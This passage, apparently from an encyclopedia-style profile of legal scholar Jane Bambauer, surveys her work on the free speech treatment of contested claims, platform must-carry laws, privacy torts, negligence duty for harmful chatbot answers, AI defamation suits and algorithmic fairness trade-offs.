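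She divides factual claims into three kinds. Accepted knowledge meets the relevant experts' standard of proof, anti-knowledge contradicts it, and contested knowledge has some evidence behind it but not enough to settle the matter. Only anti-knowledge should lose protection for being false, and even then the government may need to show harm before restricting it. For contested claims, regulators should compare the harm of allowing a false claim with the harm of suppressing a true one. If *p* is the probability that a claim is false, *H* the harm if people act on it and it is false, and *B* the benefit if they act on it and it is true, a restriction makes sense only if

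*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*.

In the 1980s, Kellogg advertised that high-fiber cereal might reduce the risk of colon cancer. Suppose the claim had a 60 percent chance of being false. If it were false, each believer would spend an extra $20 a year on more expensive cereal. If it were true, each would gain a health benefit worth $500. The average loss would be $12 from allowing the claim and $200 from banning it, so regulators should allow it even though it is probably false. The balance reverses for selenium, a supplement that sellers promoted to men with prostate cancer, because later evidence suggested that it raised their risk of death.

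Her main example is a 1970s advertising campaign in which the egg industry claimed that no reliable evidence linked eggs to heart attacks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, objected, and a federal appeals court upheld much of its order. Later studies mostly supported the industry. Bambauer adds that the FTC never asked what people would eat instead, which might well have been beef or pork. The link between eggs and heart disease is still not fully settled. A large American study in 2019 found one, but another in 2020 found none for people who ate up to one egg a day. This disagreement fits her argument that such claims belong in the contested category.

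Parts of this approach already exist in advertising law. The FTC's "Pfizer factors," which it uses to decide how much evidence an advertiser needs, include the harm of banning a claim that may be true. According to *Free Speech in the Fog of Scientific Uncertainty*, the law firm Kelley Drye's summary of a related article, Bambauer thinks regulators regularly overlook that factor. She does not want looser rules everywhere and suggests that the current standards may be right when drug companies promote medicines for unapproved uses.

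Her critics would leave regulators more discretion. Rebecca Tushnet argued in 2007 that officials and juries will sometimes misjudge which advertisements are false, but that these mistakes do no more harm than other errors in economic policy. The risk test has a related weakness, because the officials who misjudged the evidence on eggs would also have to estimate *p*, *H* and *B*. Bambauer has misjudged evidence too. In 2014 she wrote that the link between salt and heart disease or stroke had no basis in fact. In 2021 a trial of about 21,000 people in rural China found 14 percent fewer strokes among those who switched to a lower-sodium salt substitute, although its added potassium may explain some of the benefit.

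Outside advertising, the test would allow more regulation than courts do now. For example, the government would not have to prove fraud to act against a website that urged diabetics to stop taking insulin. This is somewhat at odds with the suspicion of beneficial censorship in *Information Libertarianism*, though the requirement to show concrete harm reduces the conflict.

### Platforms and the parade

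Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 limiting how large social media companies remove or demote posts. Supporters of such "must-carry" rules cited earlier cases in which the Supreme Court let the government open private channels to other speakers. In *Platforms*, Bambauer, Rollins and Yesue (2022) examined these precedents and concluded that none fits.

| Venue and case | Reason for requiring access | Why platforms differ |
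|---|---|---|
| Post office, *Hannegan v. Esquire* (1946) | The government runs the service | Platforms are private and have their own views about content |
| News agency, *Associated Press* (1945) | Members could shut out competing newspapers | Banning users creates demand for rival platforms |
| Broadcasting, *Red Lion* (1969) | Frequencies are scarce and need a license | Anyone can open a website |
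| Cable television, *Turner* (1997) | Channels were limited and viewers rarely switched away | Users can change sites in seconds |
| Company town, *Marsh* (1946) | Residents had little reason to leave | Nobody has to live on Facebook |
| Shopping mall, *PruneYard* (1980) | Malls held much of the local public's attention | People can use several sites in a day |
| Internet provider, *U.S. Telecom* (2016) | Providers carried nearly everything without selecting it | Users choose platforms partly for their selection |

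They found the closest match in *Hurley* (1995), in which the Court let the organizers of Boston's St. Patrick's Day parade exclude a gay and lesbian group. The organizers admitted almost everyone else, but their choices still expressed something. Facebook's rules against pornography and false names likewise convey a rough standard of decency, even if the resulting feed is "borderline incoherent."

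Most of these distinctions depend on the claim that platforms cannot stop their audience from going elsewhere. Bambauer and colleagues cite Parler, which advertised looser rules and had about 15 million users by January 2021. Parler then went offline after Amazon stopped hosting it. They concede that hosting companies may be a bottleneck and that *Associated Press* might apply to these companies. Their argument also works better for readers, who can open another site at once, than for speakers, who may lose their audience if Facebook bans them. They recommend that platforms explain their decisions and give users more control over their feeds, and think the government might require some of this disclosure.

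The Supreme Court considered the Florida and Texas laws in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). *First Amendment Governance* notes that the Court decided the case on the criteria for a facial challenge, which asks a court to strike down a whole law instead of one use of it. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the laws' full range of applications. But Justice Elena Kagan, relying partly on *Hurley*, also wrote for the majority that a platform engages in expression when it compiles a feed under its own content rules, and that a state may not interfere merely to achieve a better balance of views.

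This largely agrees with the 2022 essay, but the Court left open whether the same protection covers feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behavior and don't apply the platform's own content standards. Bambauer and colleagues defend platforms largely on the ground that platforms compete to give users what they want. The more completely a platform does that, the harder it may be to show that its feed expresses the platform's own message.

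### What users want

The defense that platforms give users what they want is stronger if users want accurate information. The 2022 essay admitted that people might choose feeds that reinforce what they already believe, and called this bad for the country. Bambauer has returned to the subject in two articles that the University of Florida Levin College of Law lists as forthcoming in 2026: *Curation as Competition, Curation as Vice*, with Gerald Adams, in the *Florida Law Review*, and *The Demand for Bullshit and Its Improbable Legal Solutions*, with Lila Greenberg, in the *Journal of Free Speech Law*.

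In February 2025 the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications announced a $918,000 Knight Foundation grant to university researchers, and it lists the award on Bambauer's profile. The project studies how much people want online information that confirms their beliefs and how much they want the truth. If most people want confirmation, competing platforms will tend to supply it, and disclosure rules will do little to change people's choices. Better disclosure and user controls could help if people want the truth but struggle to recognize it.

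### Free Speech Unmuted

Since at least February 2024, Bambauer has also explained free speech law to a general audience on *Free Speech Unmuted*, a Hoover Institution podcast she hosts with the First Amendment scholar Eugene Volokh. They had released 44 episodes by late October 2026. They usually discuss a current dispute and the relevant precedents, sometimes with a guest. Their subjects have included defamation, police cameras, student speech, flag burning, the copyright risks of revealing a plot twist, and the deportation of non-citizens for what they say.

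In September 2026 they discussed President Trump's attempt to bar CNN, MS NOW and Politico from the White House for "biased" coverage. Both hosts considered the law surprisingly clear. The press briefing room is a forum from which officials may not exclude reporters for their views, but the president may choose whom to talk to in the Oval Office. A judge had already ordered the White House to restore access on due process grounds, without deciding the free speech question. The hosts also stressed that the First Amendment "is not a Freedom of Information Act." Bambauer made the same distinction in 2014, when she described the right to create knowledge as a negative right, meaning that the government may not obstruct people trying to learn something but need not supply them with information.

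## Tort law and responsibility for harm from AI

Bambauer opposes many privacy laws, but she would expand the old tort of intrusion upon seclusion. This tort covers offensively prying into someone's private affairs, whether or not anyone publishes what the intruder learns. Bambauer (2012) argued in *The New Intrusion* that it could deal with modern tracking better than laws that give people control over data about themselves.

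### Torts before AI

Her model is a 1970 case about General Motors' surveillance of Ralph Nader. The company had learned that Nader was writing a book attacking the American car industry, and it hired people to follow him. One of them stood close enough to him at a bank to see which bills the teller handed over. New York's highest court held that such surveillance could be intrusive even in a public place. Bambauer stresses that the agent would have been just as liable whether Nader received $20 or $2,000, because the wrong was the act of watching him.

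Bambauer divides the flow of personal information into four stages: observation, capture (making a record), dissemination and use. Most privacy proposals regulate dissemination and use. She would instead attach liability to observation and reduce the intrusion tort to two elements, an observation and its offensiveness. An online store that logs every product a customer views resembles an agent who follows Ralph Nader around a shop and notes each cereal box he picks up. The store would be liable if someone observed the data offensively, but not merely for creating the log, which its technology needs to work.

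Much online tracking has no human observer, because software can sort and act on browsing records that no employee reads. In 2020 a federal appeals court let Facebook users sue for intrusion over the company's mass collection of their browsing data. In *Liking the Intrusion Analysis in In Re Facebook*, Bambauer (2024) welcomed the decision and wrote that it cleared up puzzles in "my own thinking." Her approval suggests that she now separates observing from recording less sharply than she did in 2012.

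She has also used tort law to criticize prison sentences. Courts sometimes add punitive damages, which punish the defendant, to the damages that compensate the victim. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down $145 million in punitive damages awarded on top of $1 million in compensation, and indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. In *From Damage Caps to Decarceration*, Bambauer and Roth (2021) argued that a similar limit should apply to criminal sentences. The Court has upheld a sentence of 25 years to life for stealing three golf clubs worth $399 each, so a company that commits insurance fraud has more protection from excessive punishment than a thief does.

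To apply the limit, a court must express the harm of a crime in prison time. Bambauer and Roth propose asking people how long they would be willing to spend in prison to avoid being the victim. If the typical answer for a burglary were two months, a sentence much longer than 20 months would be suspect. Their first survey supported the view that some crimes routinely bring grossly disproportionate sentences. But most people have never been to prison and may misjudge what two months there would be like.

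The limit could also weaken deterrence when police rarely catch offenders. In the standard economic theory, a crime that police solve 15 percent of the time needs a penalty about 6.7 times the harm, which the limit allows, but a crime they solve 5 percent of the time needs a penalty 20 times the harm, which exceeds the limit. The limit is therefore easier to defend if detection improves. This fits Bambauer's later work on filtered dragnets, in which she proposed milder punishment in exchange for better detection.

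In her recent work on tort law, Bambauer returns to speech. Her casebook covers many torts that people commit with words, such as fraud and defamation. In February 2025 she and Ellen Bublick, a co-author of the casebook, published *Should Tort Law Care About Police Officers?*, a reply to *The Plaintiff Police* by Sarah Swan, a law professor at Rutgers. Lawsuits by police can raise free speech problems. For example, an officer injured by an object that someone threw at a 2016 protest in Baton Rouge sued an organizer, DeRay Mckesson, for negligence. Louisiana's highest court held in 2022 that state law could impose a duty on Mckesson. Bambauer is now writing about "protest torts" with Bublick and Eugene Volokh, according to the University of Florida Levin College of Law.

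### Why duty comes first

Chatbots raise a similar problem, because people may get hurt by acting on what a chatbot tells them. A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and damage. A judge normally decides whether a duty exists, often from the written complaint alone, while a jury usually decides whether the defendant was careless. If the judge finds no duty at the complaint stage, the case ends before the company has to hand over evidence, even if the plaintiff could have proved everything else.

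Bambauer's *Negligent AI Speech: Some Thoughts About Duty* (2023) therefore concentrates on this first step. In the introduction, which The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted, she notes that courts have long built free speech principles into the rules on duty. She also explains that AI puts pressure on those rules by changing who produces bad advice. People have always given each other bad advice, and the internet made it more visible, but it came from billions of scattered speakers. Now much of it comes from the AI systems of a few rich companies, which make attractive defendants.

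Margot Kaminski, reviewing the essay for Jotwell, describes its three groups of cases. In the first, a user relies on an AI system's answer and is injured. In the second, the user's reliance injures someone else. In the third, nobody consulted the system, but it would have given an accurate answer that prevented the injury. This third group could change the duties of people as well as AI companies, since a doctor might one day be negligent for failing to consult a reliable system.

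### One wrong answer about health

Suppose a woman who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot whether she can also take ibuprofen for back pain. It tells her the combination is safe, but taking the two drugs together raises the risk of bleeding, and she ends up in hospital. Whether she can sue the chatbot's maker depends largely on what a court thinks the chatbot resembles.

If the chatbot resembles a book, the woman will probably lose her case. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. The court placed "a high priority on the unfettered exchange of ideas," as quoted in Middle Tennessee State University's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI*. Bambauer thinks developers should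 not be liable where the comparison to a book fits. But the woman had told the chatbot which drugs she meant to combine, while a publisher cannot know which mushrooms a particular reader will eat.

A stranger at a bus stop who gave the same answer would usually owe her no duty either, because she would have little reason to trust a stranger about her health. This result depends more on the facts, since American tort law sometimes makes people liable for carelessly giving false information when a listener reasonably relies on it and is physically hurt. Volokh and Bambauer discussed how courts might treat AI companies in *AI And Free Speech*, an episode of their podcast. Bambauer could imagine a rule under which liability depended on whether the speaker knew the listener was likely to act on the answer and could have foreseen the injury. The woman would have a better claim under that rule than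 someone who had asked only what ibuprofen is for. A court would still have to decide whether the company "knew" something that the woman had told only its software.

A pharmacist who gave the answer would owe her a duty of care, and she could win by showing that a reasonable pharmacist would have warned her. Courts might impose a similar duty on a company that sells a specialized medical chatbot. She would then have to prove that the company was careless and that its answer caused the bleeding. One mistake might not be enough to prove carelessness if the company had tested the system thoroughly.

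Bambauer also compares chatbots to "wandering precocious children," a comparison she calls "useful, if strained." Parents can be liable for negligent supervision if they fail to anticipate a danger, though they are not responsible for everything a child does. By this comparison, a court would look at how the company finds and corrects repeated errors. The woman's claim would be strong if the company had ignored 50 earlier complaints about warfarin, but weak if hers was the first.

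According to the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, Bambauer suggests that courts start by presuming that AI output should be treated like Google search results or mass media, which would usually mean no duty of care. The comparison with search results is doubtful, because a search engine mainly directs people to pages that others wrote. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects online companies from liability for other people's posts, but Volokh argues that it does not protect a company whose program composes the harmful statement itself.

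### Too broad, too narrow or both

Bambauer concludes that existing duty rules could be "too broad, too narrow, or both at the same time" unless courts adapt them. She judges the rules by whether they deter the right amount of harm. A duty rule based on the comparison to books would be too narrow if a company could cheaply correct its AI's answer about warfarin but had no legal reason to do so.

A broad duty can discourage a useful service because the company pays for its errors but doesn't receive most of the benefit of its correct answers. Suppose a chatbot's answers about drugs bring users $20 million in health benefits, cause $5 million in injuries and earn the company $1 million. The public is $15 million better off, but if the company had to pay for every injury, it would lose $4 million and stop answering. A court could also be too strict with one product and too lenient with another,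 by imposing strict duties on a carefully tested medical chatbot because it resembles a doctor and none on a careless general chatbot because it resembles a book.

Under negligence law, a company that takes reasonable care is not liable even if some of its answers cause harm. Bambauer fears that this safeguard against excessive liability will fail. She said on the podcast that having so few companies to target may tempt lawmakers to demand an unreasonable level of accuracy. A legal rule defining reasonable testing would address this risk more directly than a rule that no duty exists.

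Other scholars would let more claims past the duty stage. Abungu (2026) wants courts to adopt clear duty rules that favor plaintiffs, and to examine the facts closely only when deciding breach and proximate cause (whether the harm is closely enough connected to the careless act). This approach would help the woman obtain the company's testing records, which she might need to prove carelessness. It would also make companies pay to defend more claims that fail.

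In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) would extend the duty to some economic and emotional injuries, which negligence law often leaves uncompensated. The extension would apply when an AI model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong, and might cover a chatbot that tricked someone out of their savings. Bambauer's objection to compensating people for anxiety after data breaches has less force against a duty limited to serious wrongdoing. Ramakrishnan also considers tort law inadequate for the most advanced AI and wants government or independent experts to assess that AI's risks in advance.

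### Whether a chatbot's answer is speech

A federal court in Orlando considered duty and free speech in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14 after months of conversations with a companion chatbot, and his mother sued its maker. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She let the company invoke its users' First Amendment rights but was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, according to *The Listener's First Amendment*. She relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion in *Moody v. NetChoice* that an algorithm may not be expressive if it just shows people what it calculates they will like.

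In *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, a comment published the next day, Bambauer called this reasoning untenable. A superhero film is still speech even if Disney makes it entirely to please paying customers. She thought a chatbot's output was even more clearly expressive, because it consists of words that respond to a listener's questions. She agreed with Conway on product liability, which makes sellers responsible for defective products. Conway let those claims proceed over design failures, such as not confirming users' ages, but not over the ideas in the conversations. The two may be hard to separate in a chatbot designed to keep people talking, since the design works through what the chatbot says. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

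In *AI outputs are not protected speech*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Bambauer. He argues that speech needs a speaker with constitutional rights, which an AI system lacks. In his view, the system's answers do not express its maker's views, because the maker built it to produce almost any content. They are not the user's speech either, just as a person's reply is not the speech of whoever asked the question. He accepts that some First Amendment protection remains, but not the protection given to speech itself.

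Bambauer and Volokh reply that the First Amendment also protects listeners. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask for foreign communist propaganda before the post office would deliver it. The Court relied on the recipients' rights and did not decide whether the foreign senders had any. Under Bambauer's motive test from *Is Data Speech?*, the First Amendment also applies if the government restricts an answer because it fears what readers will learn or do. The digital rights group EFF warned in *Garcia* that governments could otherwise ban chatbots that criticize them. Salib's theory explains well why an answer need not be anyone's opinion, but the listener argument is a stronger reason to block political censorship.

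Whether free speech law covers AI output matters less for the warfarin case. Bambauer has "little doubt" that it does, but she writes that it gives companies nowhere near absolute immunity from negligence claims over physical harm. Salib compares AI output to a child's words, which are not the parents' expression. If he is right, a court could still decide that the company owed no duty. But Bambauer's own comparison with children shows how a company could be responsible for output that isn't its expression, since parents can be responsible for careless supervision without being the speaker.

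### False statements about people

Defamation claims raise a different difficulty, because liability often depends on the speaker's state of mind. A public figure must prove "actual malice," meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. An AI company usually knows nothing about a particular answer before its program produces it. Nina Brown's *Bots Behaving Badly* (2023) proposes using product liability instead. A chatbot might have a design defect if its maker trained it on data full of falsehoods, failed to test it or did little to reduce invented statements. Kaminski doubts that this approach will survive *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), in which the Supreme Court insisted on proof of a speaker's state of mind.

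Bambauer would accept product liability only if plaintiffs had to show that a safer design was available and would not cause other problems. For example, a filter that blocked every statement about a person's criminal record would prevent some libel but also hide genuine convictions. She has similar doubts about Volokh's proposal that companies block specific false statements once someone reports them, because people could use the process to remove true ones. Lidsky and Daves, in *Inevitable Errors*, would require companies to warn users about invented statements and keep records for a limited time. Companies that did so would receive the law's more lenient treatment of distributors of information.

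A lawsuit against Google by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, may test some of these ideas. He alleges that Google's AI tools produced defamatory statements about him. He had earlier brought a similar suit against Meta, which Volokh and Bambauer (2025) discussed on their podcast. On July 24, 2026, the Delaware Superior Court rejected Google's attempt to end the case (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). His claims for emotional distress can also proceed to discovery, when each side must hand over evidence (Fox News, *Conservative activist Robby Starbuck notches major legal win against Google*, 2026). The court has not decided whether Google is liable.

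Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, calls Starbuck's theory of actual malice "sensational" because it uses the chatbot's own alleged statements against Google. Such evidence seems weak in a case about a chatbot that invents things. Proof that Google's employees knew about particular false statements and didn't correct them would be much stronger.

### Fair enough

Bambauer's condition for product liability is that a safer design must not create other problems. The same concern is central to her work on algorithmic fairness with Tal Zarsky, the law dean at the University of Haifa. *The Algorithm Game* (2018) is about people who change their behavior to get better treatment from an algorithm. *When a Small Change Makes a Big Difference* (2022), which they wrote with Jonathan Mayer, is about algorithms that treat nearly identical people very differently.

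*Fair-Enough AI* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2025) opens with a court choosing software to predict which defendants would be dangerous if released before trial. None of the three options is best on accuracy, bias and privacy together. Option A is fairly accurate but more often overstates the risk for Black and male defendants. Option B spreads its errors evenly but makes slightly more of them. Option C is as accurate as A and spreads its errors as evenly as B, but it needs more sensitive personal data.

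Even a single aim, such as avoiding bias, can conflict with itself. Suppose a tool labels some defendants high risk in two groups of 1,000 people, and one group has a higher rate of reoffending:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders labeled high risk | 300 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Others labeled high risk | 200 | 80 |
| Share of high-risk labels that are correct | 60% | 60% |
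| Share of harmless people wrongly labeled | 40% | 10% |

The label is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool catches the same share of reoffenders in each. But a person who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be labeled in Group 1 as in the other group. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the tool is imperfect, no adjustment can make all three percentages equal across the groups.

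Bambauer and Zarsky argue that regulators avoid such choices and then criticize whatever developers choose. They cite the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which condemned a lender's algorithm for charging graduates of a historically Black university more. The underlying study used three fictional applicants, from Howard, New Mexico State and New York University, and could not separate racial bias from differences in the schools' costs or their graduates' job prospects. They agree with the Blueprint's criticism of a medical algorithm that used past spending to measure patients' needs. Black patients had often gone without treatment, so they looked healthier than they were. A better measure could reduce the bias without making the tool worse in other ways.

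Bambauer and Zarsky want regulators to concentrate on avoidable defects of this kind and to set priorities in advance when aims conflict. Where the law sets no priority, developers should make the trade-offs deliberately, and regulators should accept a well-considered choice as "fair enough." A company could exploit this standard by choosing the trade-off that costs it least and then writing a thoughtful justification. Bambauer and Zarsky warn that vague frameworks can become check-the-box procedures. To prevent this, a regulator would need to examine the alternatives a company rejected, including their effects on people who had no say in the choice.
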